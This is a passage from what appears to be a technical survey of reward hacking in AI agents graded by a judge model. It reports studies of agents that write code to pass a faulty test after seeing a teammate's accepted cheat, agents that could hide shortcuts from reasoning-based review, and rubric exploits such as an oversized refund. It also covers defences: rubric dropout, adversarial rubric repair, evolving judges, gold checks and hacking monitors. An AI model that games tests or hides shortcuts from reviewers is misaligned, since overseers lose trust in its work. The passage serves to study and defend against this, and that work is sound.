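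A critique can become a penalty if developers convert it into a score or keep only the attempts whose reasoning the chief approves, because an attempt that hides a shortcut is then more likely to pass. Methods such as SDPO, which adjust the probability of each word after feedback, might also change how the agent describes its reasons without changing its actions.

These differences follow from how the methods work, but the results above do not measure them. A direct test would train copies of one agent on tasks that allow shortcuts. One copy would learn from revisions made after the chief criticized its reasoning in writing, and another would be penalized whenever the chief objected to its reasoning. Researchers would then use the agents' actions to count the shortcuts each copy took, separating those its reasoning mentioned from those it did not. Until there is such a result, developers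 would be safer basing the chief's score on actions and outcomes, and keeping the reasoning as evidence of what the agent is doing.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Agents can also learn to cheat without training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all on released models with fixed weights, so the results describe behaviour in use rather than an effect of training against a chief. They are relevant to chiefs because agents on a team often see which work a reviewer has accepted or rejected.

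Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. These rates come from several of the experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (agent alone) | 7% |
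| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another AI model, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The reviewing model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat.

Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy a teammate's cheat. The first is that they treat its acceptance as permission. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. The second is that the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Labeling the cheat "rejected" removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

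The effect could carry over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem.

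Explicit warnings prevented cheating better than rejection did. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. A warning was much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating. Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

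When a chief rejects a cheat, it should also have the software remove the cheat from the shared record, and it should tell the other agents which rule the cheat broke. If developers fine-tune agents on accepted work, copied cheats could also enter the training data. Vaid did not test this fine-tuning, and used only programming problems with one faulty test.

### How well the defences work

Debate with a word limit on critiques slowed reward hacking in Kenton and colleagues' training. Developers can also change the rubric, update the chief as the agent learns, or stop training before the agent learns to exploit the chief.

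#### Leaving out criteria at random

An agent can exploit a fixed rubric because meeting the same criteria earns a reward at every step. If one criterion asks for a well-organised answer, the agent may learn to open every answer with a tidy list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. The same criteria still apply to all answers to a given question, so GRPO can compare those answers fairly.

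Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded their answers to separate questions to give a gold score. Without dropout, the 8B agent's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Late in the science training, the agent's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

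The table shows gold scores in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Agent and subject | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
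| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the damage in most cases but did not prevent it. The 8B science agent still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the late medical score was slightly lower than without dropout.

Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated only the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, and the late score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than without dropout. Other figures might also change if their runs were repeated, but the gains in science are larger and more consistent, so they are less likely to be luck.

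Rubrics often contain several versions of one requirement, so if dropout removes only some of them, the rest can keep rewarding the same trick. If each of two copies has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The largest gain again depends on the repeated 4B medical run. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

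#### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the gaps in a rubric before an agent does. Their method, RubricArmor, released in October 2026, repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacking model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. Another model confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
2. A repairing model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points. A reviewing model checks that the other valid criteria remain.

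In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check on other facts. The three refund tests have similar gaps. An agent could pass them by looking up the order, confirming that the customer asked in time, and then refunding $800 for $80 headphones. An attacking model might find this gap, and the repaired rubric would check the amount.

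On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

The researchers also trained three agents with different kinds of rubric, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On one benchmark that corrects for answer length, the weakest agent won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 22.8% after training with the best competing rubrics and 24.3% with RubricArmor. The strongest agent won 40.0%, 42.2% and 42.4%. These results show that better rubrics can produce somewhat better agents, but the researchers acknowledge that they are only indirect evidence about reward hacking. The researchers report final scores,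 not whether the reward and a gold check diverged during training. An attacking model may also miss exploits that reinforcement learning finds, and a mistake by the model that confirms defects can become part of the rubric.

#### Updating the chief during training

A repaired rubric can still become outdated as the agent changes. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole scoring system every five training steps. A language model reads the agent's recent answers and their scores, looks for signs of hacking, and proposes several changes. It can add a criterion, turn a score into a penalty or change how scores combine. Software tests each proposal on the same recent answers. A proposal replaces the current system only if it fixes the problem and still separates good answers from bad ones.

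The trained agents improved by 2.1 points on a writing benchmark and 4.8 on a role-play benchmark, and three judges rated them above agents trained by four other methods. The researchers also report less reward hacking. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that a fixed critic did no better than a judge alone. But the model that revises the scoring has biases too, and what it counts as hacking may not match what a person would. Updating the chief also makes the training score harder to interpret, since 80 points at step 200 may not reflect the same quality as 80 points at step 100. Developers who update the chief therefore need a separate gold-standard check that stays the same.

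#### Gold checks and early stopping

The dropout results strongly support stopping early. In all six rows of the table, the best score without dropout was higher than any late score with dropout. For the 8B science agent, the scores were 67.5% and 57.4%. Saving the agent at its peak would have worked better than continuing to train it with either defence setting. Choosing the highest of about 30 checks somewhat inflates the peak score, but luck is unlikely to explain a 10-point difference. Dropout is more useful when gold checks are too expensive to run often, because the exact stopping point matters less with dropout.

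A gold check must be large enough to detect a decline. With the 200 problems in Wang's experiment, an accuracy of 61% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a 3-point fall would be hard to detect. With 1,000 problems, the margin is about 3 points. Developers also need a third set of tasks to measure the final result, because they have used the gold check to choose when to stop.

An agent can keep improving after the first sign of hacking, so it is better to stop training when the gold check has failed to improve several times in a row, and then return to the best saved version. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge was accepting many more wrong answers before the agent's accuracy on training problems peaked, although some of the later improvement was only the agent giving its usual best answer more consistently.

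Training logs can help detect hacking between gold checks. The CHERRL researchers built an agent that compares early and late answers, looks for a growing habit and estimates when it began, without seeing the clean score. In five of the six hacked runs, its best version gave an estimate within 16 steps of the reference point. In the sixth, where hacking spread slowly, the estimate was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs were hacked, they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in healthy training, so developers should respond to an alarm by running the gold check rather than stopping training.
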